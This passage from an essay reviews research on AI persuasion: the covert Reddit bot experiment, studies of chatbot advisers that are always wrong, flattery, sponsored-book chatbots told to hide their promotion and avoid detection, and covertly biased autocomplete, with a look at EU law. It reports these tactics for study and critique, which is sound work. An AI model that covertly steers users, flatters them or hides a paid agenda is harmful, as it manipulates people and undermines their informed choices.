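The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum about it on 26 April. In their replies, the researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is testing a persuasive AI, and that real manipulators would not ask permission. They also said they had chosen a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views, and had checked every comment for harm.

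The first argument has some merit, because nearly all the experiments described so far used paid participants who knew they were in a study. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, but that method can't show whether a real poster would have changed their mind. Kalla's experiment is a better counterexample, since it hid the attempt to persuade from people who were already taking part in a study.

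The other two arguments are weaker. Members had asked for arguments, but on a forum whose rules banned undisclosed bots from supplying them. The checks also let through comments that one would expect them to catch. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. According to The Atlantic, another comment claimed that the theory that a controlled demolition brought down the World Trade Center had some merit.

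The researchers even told their own model, falsely, that the Reddit users had "provided informed consent". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes this claim from the prompt for guessing users' personal details.

The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say that the committee originally approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. The university told the moderators that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning and would review such studies more strictly, in coordination with the communities concerned. It also defended publication, describing the risks as minimal.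 Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. By the end of April the researchers had decided not to publish, and one of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research, but that informed consent matters because it supports people's autonomy. The information scientist Casey Fiesler disputed the claim that the risk was low, and said that the members' reaction was itself evidence of harm. The experiment may also harm the kinds of people the AI impersonated. Rape survivors who describe their experiences on the forum now do so to readers who know that an AI wrote at least one such story.

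Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the forum as a whole. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. The calculation about the baker supports her concern, because readers who think half of all such stories might be invented will discount an honest baker's story as much as a false one.

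## AI advisers that are consistently wrong

The Reddit members had no history with the accounts that answered them, but Ruth may have used her chatbot for months. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, suggests that she may still have learned very little about how far to trust it. People in the study had several conversations with an AI adviser that was always right or always wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, 67% later followed the adviser that had been right, and 21% followed the one that had been wrong. When they didn't see the correct answers, the adviser that was always wrong still persuaded 48% of them.

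### Five conversations and a track record

All four experiments began with 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a canoe floating in the pool and drops it in the water. (It falls, because the rock displaces its weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks.) Participants answered and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could revise their answers. The instructions warned them that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

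The adviser argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which established its track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

Experiment 1 had 123 American undergraduates, who talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and saw the correct answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 others who never saw the correct answers. In both, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about. Experiment 3 had 420 undergraduates, randomly assigned to see the answers or not. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer.

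The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Saw correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, unsure participants | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, confident and correct participants | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
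| 3, confident and correct participants | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the true difference could range from roughly 10 points in favour of the reliable adviser to 30 points in favour of the unreliable one. But Experiment 2 also found no sign that a good record helped, so the two results together are fairly convincing evidence that it didn't.

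The 67% is still concerning, because these participants had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable and then followed its mistake, giving up a correct answer they were almost certain of. Feedback made people respond to the adviser's record, but it also made a good adviser's first mistake harder to resist.

### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that participants mostly trusted the adviser from the start, and that their trust fell only when they saw it make mistakes. The researchers had expected people to distrust it until it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, participants sided with the chatbot in 83% of their first disagreements with it, before it had any track record.

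A simple model of learning shows why a few mistakes may not be enough. Suppose someone starts out trusting a chatbot as much as if they had already seen it give nine right answers out of ten. If they then see *n* more answers, *r* of them right, a standard estimate of its reliability is:

(9 + *r*) / (10 + *n*)

A person who starts out thinking that an adviser is right 90% of the time raises that estimate to only 93% after four right answers. Four wrong answers would lower it from 90% to 64%, which is still better than guessing. If nobody tells the person which answers were right, the estimate stays at 90%, however many conversations they have.

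This could explain why 61% of the unsure participants in Experiment 1 followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched by chance. But the explanation doesn't fit all of them. Participants rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so some evidently followed advice from a source they had already recognised as poor.

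### Why experience alone taught so little

Like the quiz takers who grew warier of Claude, people can sometimes judge an adviser by what they already know. Suppose Ruth gets 80% of two-option questions right on some subject. Over four questions, an adviser that is always right should agree with her about three times, and one that is always wrong about once. If it agrees with her once and disagrees three times, that result is much more likely to come from the adviser that is always wrong:

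(0.8 / 0.2)² = 16 times as likely

The experiments removed this clue. Participants had answered two of the first four questions wrong, so an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with them on exactly two. The clue would have been weak anyway. Even when participants were at least 90% confident, only 55% of their answers were correct, and at that accuracy the ratio falls from 16 to about 1.5. Ruth could therefore learn more from asking her chatbot about subjects she knows well than these experiments suggest, though people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know.

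Participants noticed some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, among people who never saw the answers, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The researchers estimate that, across all the experiments, this advantage for the truth rose from about 1 point among people who were 50% confident in their answer to 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

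Resisting a false claim didn't make people more sceptical of the adviser's next one, though. Perhaps, as Jones and colleagues suggest, they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In Experiment 2, participants estimated that the unreliable adviser had made more false statements than the reliable one, yet they followed both equally.

In ordinary life, people seldom get the kind of feedback that worked in the laboratory. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application can be rejected for many reasons besides bad advice about the covering letter, and many historical and political questions are never settled. If Ruth's main street closes and the shops' takings fall, she will find out long after the vote, and the cause could be the weather or a new supermarket.

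Participants also had little reason to try hard, since they earned nothing for correct answers. Conversations in the first experiment lasted an average of 1.2 minutes. Results from five short chats in one session may not hold over months of use, when a user would have more chances to notice a chatbot making an obvious mistake.

### Bare answers and human advisers

Some participants in Experiment 3 got a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" instead of a conversation, giving what it called the correct answer. This hint changed 17% of answers in the fifth round, compared with 42% for a conversation. The label alone had some influence on people who were nearly certain, but most of the persuasion depended on what the chatbot wrote. Among people who saw the correct answers, hints changed more answers after a good record (25%) than after a bad one (6%). People may have been learning how reliable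 the hints were, as they would with a weather forecast, without forming any bond with the chatbot.

Experiment 4 recruited 386 American adults online and paired some of them with GPT-5 and others with another participant. Nobody told the 263 people receiving advice whether it came from GPT-5 or a person. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone saw the correct answers. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, people's final answers matched GPT-5's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, which is no clear difference.

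GPT-5 probably did better than the human advisers because it gave better explanations, and an adviser benefits more from having been right when it explains its answers well. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend answers they didn't understand, and their messages were about a quarter as long. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, including that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The result doesn't necessarily mean that people trust machines more than each other. People with a human adviser couldn't tell whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and those who guessed that it was an AI were not noticeably easier or harder to persuade.

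### Flattery and the enjoyment of thinking

The researchers used another model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. When a chatbot flattered someone in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 71%.

This doesn't show that flattery caused the change of mind. The researchers adjusted for how participants opened the conversation, but they didn't randomly assign flattery, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. Flattery also can't be essential to a chatbot's influence, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

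People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Those one standard deviation above average on this trait were about 4 percentage points less likely to adopt the adviser's answer. People who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade. Being willing to work through an argument may matter more than having studied the subject, but its effect was small compared with the effect of seeing the correct answers.

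GPT-4.5 also occasionally helped participants by abandoning a false position. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it abandoned that position more than half the time. GPT-5 never abandoned a false position in 702 conversations, but the researchers had by then removed the most problematic questions.

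### How the form of an answer invites trust

Someone who can't check an answer may judge it by how it looks. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. The difference is the calibration gap. For example, if a model is 60% confident in an answer and users are 80% confident, the gap is 20 points. A second measure, the discrimination gap, is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

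Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. A chatbot could therefore help its users by expressing uncertainty when its internal confidence is low, although this works only for errors where that confidence is in fact low.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations improve decisions. They had 320 people judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, right or wrong, but did not noticeably improve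 the accuracy of their judgments.

Some arithmetic shows why more trust may bring so little benefit. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time. If an explanation makes people 5 points more likely to follow it regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy changes by:

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points

Such a small gain would be easy to miss in an experiment of this size. To do much better, people would need to know which predictions to reject. These participants learned after every choice whether it had been correct. From this they could learn how reliable the AI was overall, but not whether its next prediction was wrong.

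Chatbots also use persuasive language when nobody has asked them to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from 40 questions posted on Reddit. They used an LLM to look for 40 persuasive techniques and found at least one in all but three of 7,657 model replies, compared with 63.4% of popular human comments on the same questions. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of model replies and 22.6% of human comments. People relied more than the models did on negative emotion and personal testimony.

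These figures describe style more than influence, because the users were simulated and the audit could not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Its list of techniques includes encouragement and logical argument, which most people would expect in a helpful answer. The rate of logical appeals was highest, at 82%, on a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Still, the audit shows that someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question will usually get an answer structured like an argument, and the explanation experiments suggest that this makes people more willing to accept it.

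Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme case "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought. They studied it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. A typical puzzle in this test says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. (The ball costs 5 cents.)

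Puzzles like this test surrender better than the canoe question does, because almost anyone can check a proposed answer by adding two numbers. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain why people accept a wrong answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Short puzzles can't establish that, because people may think harder about a mortgage than about the price of a ball.

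### People defer, but not to everything

The best evidence that people keep some judgement of their own comes from studies of moral advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for an agreed $200 after finding an online buyer who would pay $300. In their first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed either to the model or to a human philosopher. Participants trusted the philosopher more, but the advice shifted their judgements about equally whichever source was named.

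In the second study, 490 people first put questions of their own to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give half of them useless answers. Asked about lazy teammates on a group project, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version far worse than the useful one, but when both gave the same sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, the bad record didn't reduce its influence. The gap in opinion change between people advised to act selfishly and people advised to act generously was about 24 points with the useful version and 29 with the useless one. Based on the published error estimate, the bad record could have reduced the 24-point gap by at most about 5 points.

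This result goes further than the experiments with reasoning questions, where people without feedback may not have known how bad their adviser was. The people who received the potted-plant advice certainly knew, and they still judged the next answer in isolation.

In the third study, people stopped following the advice when the reasons for it were absurd. AdviceAI now recommended the selfish choice to 663 people, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. In the absurd version, it said the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. People given no reasons, just a recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma, moved about 7 points towards the selfish choice on a 100-point scale, while those given absurd reasons moved about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if it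 does.

Good reasons did not persuade significantly more than no reasons. But the reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons, so the reasons may have had an added effect that the study couldn't reliably detect. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that adding an argument made no difference, but in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), explained recommendations had more influence than unexplained ones. Many participants in that study mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority in interviews, so even people who received reasons may partly have been deferring to the source.

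In the reasoning experiments, by contrast, a conversation was more than twice as persuasive as a bare answer. An explanation can appear to prove an answer to a physics problem, but someone wondering about the uncle's laptop probably already knows the main considerations on each side. It is also easier to get someone to move a slider a few points than to abandon an answer they were sure of.

Studies also disagree about whether trust in AI matters. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that it did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave 130 people ChatGPT's objections to their judgements about two dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. About a third switched sides in each dilemma. General trust in AI did not predict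 who would switch, but low confidence in the first judgement did. Everyone received objections, so some people might have switched just because they were asked twice. Low confidence also made people easier to persuade in the reasoning experiments, so it is a more consistent predictor than general trust in AI.

### When it is reasonable to follow a chatbot

Following a chatbot can be as sensible as taking a pharmacist's word about a dose, if the chatbot is reliable enough. Suppose Ruth is right about a two-option question with probability *s*, her adviser is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is:

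*a*(1 − *s*) / [*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*s*]

This is above one half whenever *a* is greater than *s*. Participants in the first experiment initially answered 49% of the questions correctly. If they assumed the adviser was right 90% of the time, which is plausible for a chatbot on questions like these, they should have been about 90% sure that it was right when it disagreed with them. Even on the answers they were most confident about, where they were right 55% of the time, they should have been 88% sure. Many of the people who followed the wrong adviser without feedback were therefore making a reasonable choice. The experimenters had deliberately made the adviser wrong, though the consent form had warned participants that the study involved some deception.

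Deferring to the adviser stops being a reasonable bet once a person has good evidence that it is less reliable than they are on this kind of question. Seeing it make four mistakes in a row is such evidence, unless they had strong grounds for trusting it beforehand. An overall success rate can also mislead. A chatbot that is right about 90% of tax questions may do much worse on the effects of street closures, so Ruth needs to know how reliable it is on questions like hers.

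Some questions also call for more than a correct answer. Landes and colleagues note that many philosophers think there is something wrong with believing that eating meat is immoral only because a friend or a priest said so. Even if the belief is right, they argue, someone who defers like this doesn't develop their own moral understanding. Ruth could reasonably take a chatbot's word for how many empty shops another town has, but she has more reason to weigh the interests herself if the closure would help the cafés and hurt people who can't walk far.

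The formula also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are accidental. If someone has instructed a chatbot to argue for one side, its record on other questions no longer shows how likely it is to be right on this one. Users may not recognise the difference. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked people who had seen the adviser fail repeatedly whether it was mistaken or had been told to argue for wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the explanation that it was mistaken 5.7 and the true explanation, that it was following instructions, 5.9.

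## Shopping chatbots and writing assistants whose influence goes unnoticed

A shop has an ordinary commercial reason to tell its chatbot which products to favour. Suppose Ruth asks an online bookshop's assistant for a novel to read on the train. It shows her five and describes one noticeably more favourably because the publisher has paid for this. She may find no false claim in the description, and the novel may well be good.

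### Five ways to sell a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far such a chatbot can steer people. They ran two experiments in January and February 2026, in which 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book, but because of logistical problems the researchers later paid them its price instead. Software marked a random fifth of the titles on display as sponsored. Because the titles were picked at random, sponsored books were on average as good as the rest, and people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

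Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and descriptions from the catalogue. For a third group, the chatbot wrote the descriptions itself, under instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never admit to doing so.

The February experiment added two more groups that used a persuading chatbot. One group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. For the other group, the researchers told the chatbot to hide the sponsorship and to be subtle enough that nobody would suspect it.

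Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's detection score was the percentage of those picks that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
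| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, told to avoid detection | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference to what people chose, but telling the chatbot to persuade them shifted their choices by 34 percentage points. Across the five leading models tested, the rate for the persuading chatbot ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, those differences could be due to chance.

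Salvi and colleagues had three other models label the tactics the chatbots used in every book description. The chatbots nearly always praised the sponsored book in glowing terms, and often explained why it suited this particular reader. They seldom contradicted the catalogue, but they often made claims about a book's reception that nobody could check against it. They also undersold the other four books by adding caveats or describing them in a flat line or two. On average, the sponsored book's description was 67 words longer.

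Underselling the other books was more strongly associated with success than any kind of praise. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that underselling caused readers' choices, but it is a plausible explanation. A reader comparing five descriptions will naturally assume that whoever wrote them tried equally hard with each. If Ruth reads that one novel is "a gripping story for anyone who loved your last three favourites" and another is "a family saga set in Norway", the difference reflects the chatbot's effort more than the books themselves.

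She could correct this by looking up the Norwegian novel. The researchers asked participants not to look up the books, which removed the check most likely to help them. Real shoppers can search, though few would look up all five books before choosing one to read on the train.

### Noticing the push

Most participants noticed no bias. Among those who noticed it in the persuading chatbot, the average detection score was 80.1%, so the favoured book was not hard to identify once someone thought to look. But some reports of bias were probably guesses, since about one in nine people who used the search page also reported bias, and their picks were hardly better than chance.

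The result for the group with labels is harder to interpret. These people had read a warning and seen the word "Sponsored", yet 60% reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the way the chatbot was arguing. Another possibility is that they didn't regard an openly labelled advertisement as bias, in which case the score would understate how many of them knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books.

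Avoiding detection made the chatbot much less influential. The openly enthusiastic version beat the neutral chatbot by 34.4 points, while the subtle version beat it by only 13.8, about 60% less. To avoid suspicion, the subtle chatbot had to treat the other books more fairly. It was instructed to keep all the descriptions about the same length, and it gave the unsponsored books a flat description only 8 points more often than the sponsored one, compared with 42 points for the enthusiastic version. Measured differences in tactics and wording statistically account for more than 90% of the gap in influence between the two versions.

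A seller who fears that readers might notice an unfair comparison has to tell them more about the alternatives. This gives readers some protection even when they don't notice it, but the protection is incomplete. The subtle chatbot sold considerably more sponsored books than the neutral one, even though people reported bias in it only slightly more often, a difference that could be chance.

### Did people want the books they chose?

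After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books they had sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

In the group with the plain persuading chatbot, about 152 of 404 people had kept their book. After learning the truth, 26 of them gave it up, so roughly five in six still kept it. Five others switched the opposite way, giving up the dollar. In the search group, 10 of about 133 gave up their book.

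Some of those 152 people had chosen an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider. If they picked sponsored books at the same rate as the rest of their group, about 93 of them had one. Even if all 26 people who changed their minds were among those 93, about 72% of the 93 would still have kept their sponsored book.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have taken the cash. But the offer tested only whether the book was worth more than a dollar to them. Suppose the sponsored novel is worth $2 to Ruth, and the Norwegian one, fairly described, would have been worth $4. She would keep the sponsored novel rather than take the dollar, both before and after the explanation, and the results would not show that she had lost $2 in value because of the chatbot. A better test would have let people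 read neutral descriptions of all five books after the explanation and then swap.

The results also don't distinguish a real preference from a rationalisation. People often come to like something more because they have chosen it, and the chatbot had given these participants reasons for their choice. Someone rationalising their choice would also keep the book and report being confident that it suited them. Participants in all five groups were about equally confident.

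Perhaps many participants had no strong preference. All five books came from a search for what the participant had asked for, in a catalogue built from lists of readers' favourites. Most people also gave up their book, which had an average price of $7.40, for one dollar. If they had no strong preference, a chatbot could determine which book they chose without overriding anything they cared about. The 61.2% would then be less alarming as a measure of harm, and a doubtful guide to how people would choose a mortgage or a medical treatment. But Ruth could be happy with her novel and still object that she mistook an advertisement for advice.

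### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Ruth at least knows that the bookshop's assistant is recommending something. But if she uses software that suggests how to finish her sentences when she writes to the council about the main street, she may not think of the software as giving her an opinion.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided, while the others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. They could accept its words one at a time, ask for another suggestion or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some participants that social media is good for society, and to others that it is bad.

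People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people whose assistant was critical of it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The effect was larger among people who finished quickly, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

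Their opinions shifted too. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The shifts were modest, at about 0.2 standard deviations, but the participants had spent only about six minutes on the whole study.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% recognised that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed. About a fifth of those who disagreed with the assistant thought it had influenced their argument. People who report no influence can be right, since an average shift doesn't show which individuals changed.

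*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026), a follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, tested more divisive questions in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware that its suggestions were biased.

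Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because earlier research had found that warnings and debriefings can protect people from misinformation.

### When the user seems to be the author

People can evaluate a message critically only if they recognise it as a message. Suppose Ruth is writing a letter and types "I think closing the street would", and her writing assistant offers "bring more people into the centre". The suggestion isn't presented as an argument and nobody seems to be addressing her, so she is more likely to ask whether the words fit her sentence than whether they are true. Once she accepts the suggestion, the claim is part of her own letter, and people don't usually check their own writing for attempts to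 mislead them.

Writing the words may then change what she thinks. Jakesch and colleagues point to self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm opinions partly infer their opinions from what they do. Someone who has just written five sentences in favour of the closure may conclude that she supports it. The people who argued an assigned side against GPT-4 may have persuaded themselves of it in a similar way, although they knew they hadn't chosen it.

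A simpler explanation is that the suggestions may have raised real benefits or drawbacks of social media that people hadn't considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect, because the assistant affected the first sentence about as much as the last, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. That evidence is fairly weak, since a suggestion can raise a new consideration in the first sentence as easily as in the fifth.

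Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that, in the later experiments, the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. If information alone were responsible, reading the arguments should have worked about as well. But people may pay more attention to text they have to fit into their own, so the comparison doesn't prove that they inferred their opinions from their behaviour.

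A biased assistant could also influence people by directing what they think about. If every suggestion mentions a benefit of the closure, Ruth may think hard about the issue but spend that effort coming up with further benefits, and never consider the drawbacks. This would also help explain why the warnings failed. Knowing that the assistant was biased might lead her to distrust its words, but it wouldn't supply the objections she never thought of, and she would have no obvious reason to distrust arguments she had come up with herself.

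### What a label can and can't tell people

The most common proposal for messages that plainly come from somebody else is to label the ones an AI wrote. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Each person read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

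The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and most people believed the label they saw. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points, interval −1.7 to 2.0). Messages labelled as AI raised support by about one point less than those labelled as human, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the messages moved older people about three points less when labelled as AI than when labelled as human. Gallegos and colleagues published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026.

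These readers had little reason to doubt the messages, because the researchers had corrected any factual errors and the label described the AI as an expert. Without a label, 31% already thought that an AI had written the message, and many others were unsure. A label that said only "AI-generated" might have reduced the messages' influence more, but the wider evidence is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI.

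Labels have worked better on pictures. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labelling an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because a camera was there, and the label removes that reason for believing it. The strength of an argument that student athletes earn money for their colleges doesn't depend in the same way on who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that factual, logical messages may be persuasive regardless of their source.

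A persuader's motive ought to matter more than whether the persuader is human, because motive affects which facts they mention. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, seeing the campaign chatbot's instructions roughly halved its effect, while an AI label alone made no difference. In the bookshop study, participants who saw the warning and labels also knew which books the chatbot was promoting and that it was doing so deliberately, but they chose a sponsored book only 5.7 percentage points less often. That estimate is imprecise. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the true effect could be anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

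One reason the label may have done so little is that it marked only the sponsored books, not the ones the chatbot had undersold. Suppose Ruth would give all five novels 6 out of 10 if she read fair descriptions of them. The chatbot's praise raises the sponsored one to 8, and its lukewarm descriptions lower the others to 4. Ruth sees the label, sensibly discounts the praise and takes the sponsored novel back down to 6. She still rates it two points above the others, because the label gave her no reason to raise their scores.

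The two tasks also differed in what a suspicious person could do. Someone who distrusts a campaign chatbot can keep their old opinion, but the shoppers had to pick a book and were free to choose the sponsored one if it still looked best. They may also have been so used to sponsored results that they learned little from the label, whereas reading a chatbot's hidden instructions is unusual and rather unpleasant.

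Salvi and colleagues think that labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating recommendation from advertising, letting outsiders audit a chatbot's instructions, or limiting the techniques it may use. Their experiment offers some support for limiting techniques. The chatbot told to be subtle was also told to keep its descriptions similar in length, and it lost 20.5 points, much more than labelling took away. Nobody has shown that the length rule alone would cause this drop, but it would be easy to test by giving an openly promotional chatbot the same rule without telling it to hide anything.

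### What European law requires

Article 5(1)(a) is one of the two main places where the EU's AI Act deals with hidden influence. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the prohibitions still apply.

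The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, whatever a system's risk category. Companies that provide chatbots must tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. They must also disclose AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital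 Omnibus reshapes the timeline*.

The persuading bookshop chatbot would probably satisfy Article 50, because its users knew they were talking to an AI and the article does not require a chatbot to disclose who is paying for its recommendations. EU consumer law separately restricts hidden advertising, so a real shop could not assume it was free to copy the experiment. Article 5 seems more relevant, because the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its purpose and it changed what about a third of its users chose. But the article's requirement of significant harm would be hard to meet when users only bought a slightly less suitable novel. A chatbot that used the same methods to steer people towards ruinous loans would be much more likely to break the law.

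Biased writing assistants are even harder to regulate under either article. Article 5 covers effects as well as aims, which avoids part of the philosophical dispute over whether manipulation requires intent. But the technique must be subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative, and a model may be biased only because its training data was. Even if a company chose the bias, a regulator would have to show that a shift in opinion about the death penalty was likely to cause significant harm.

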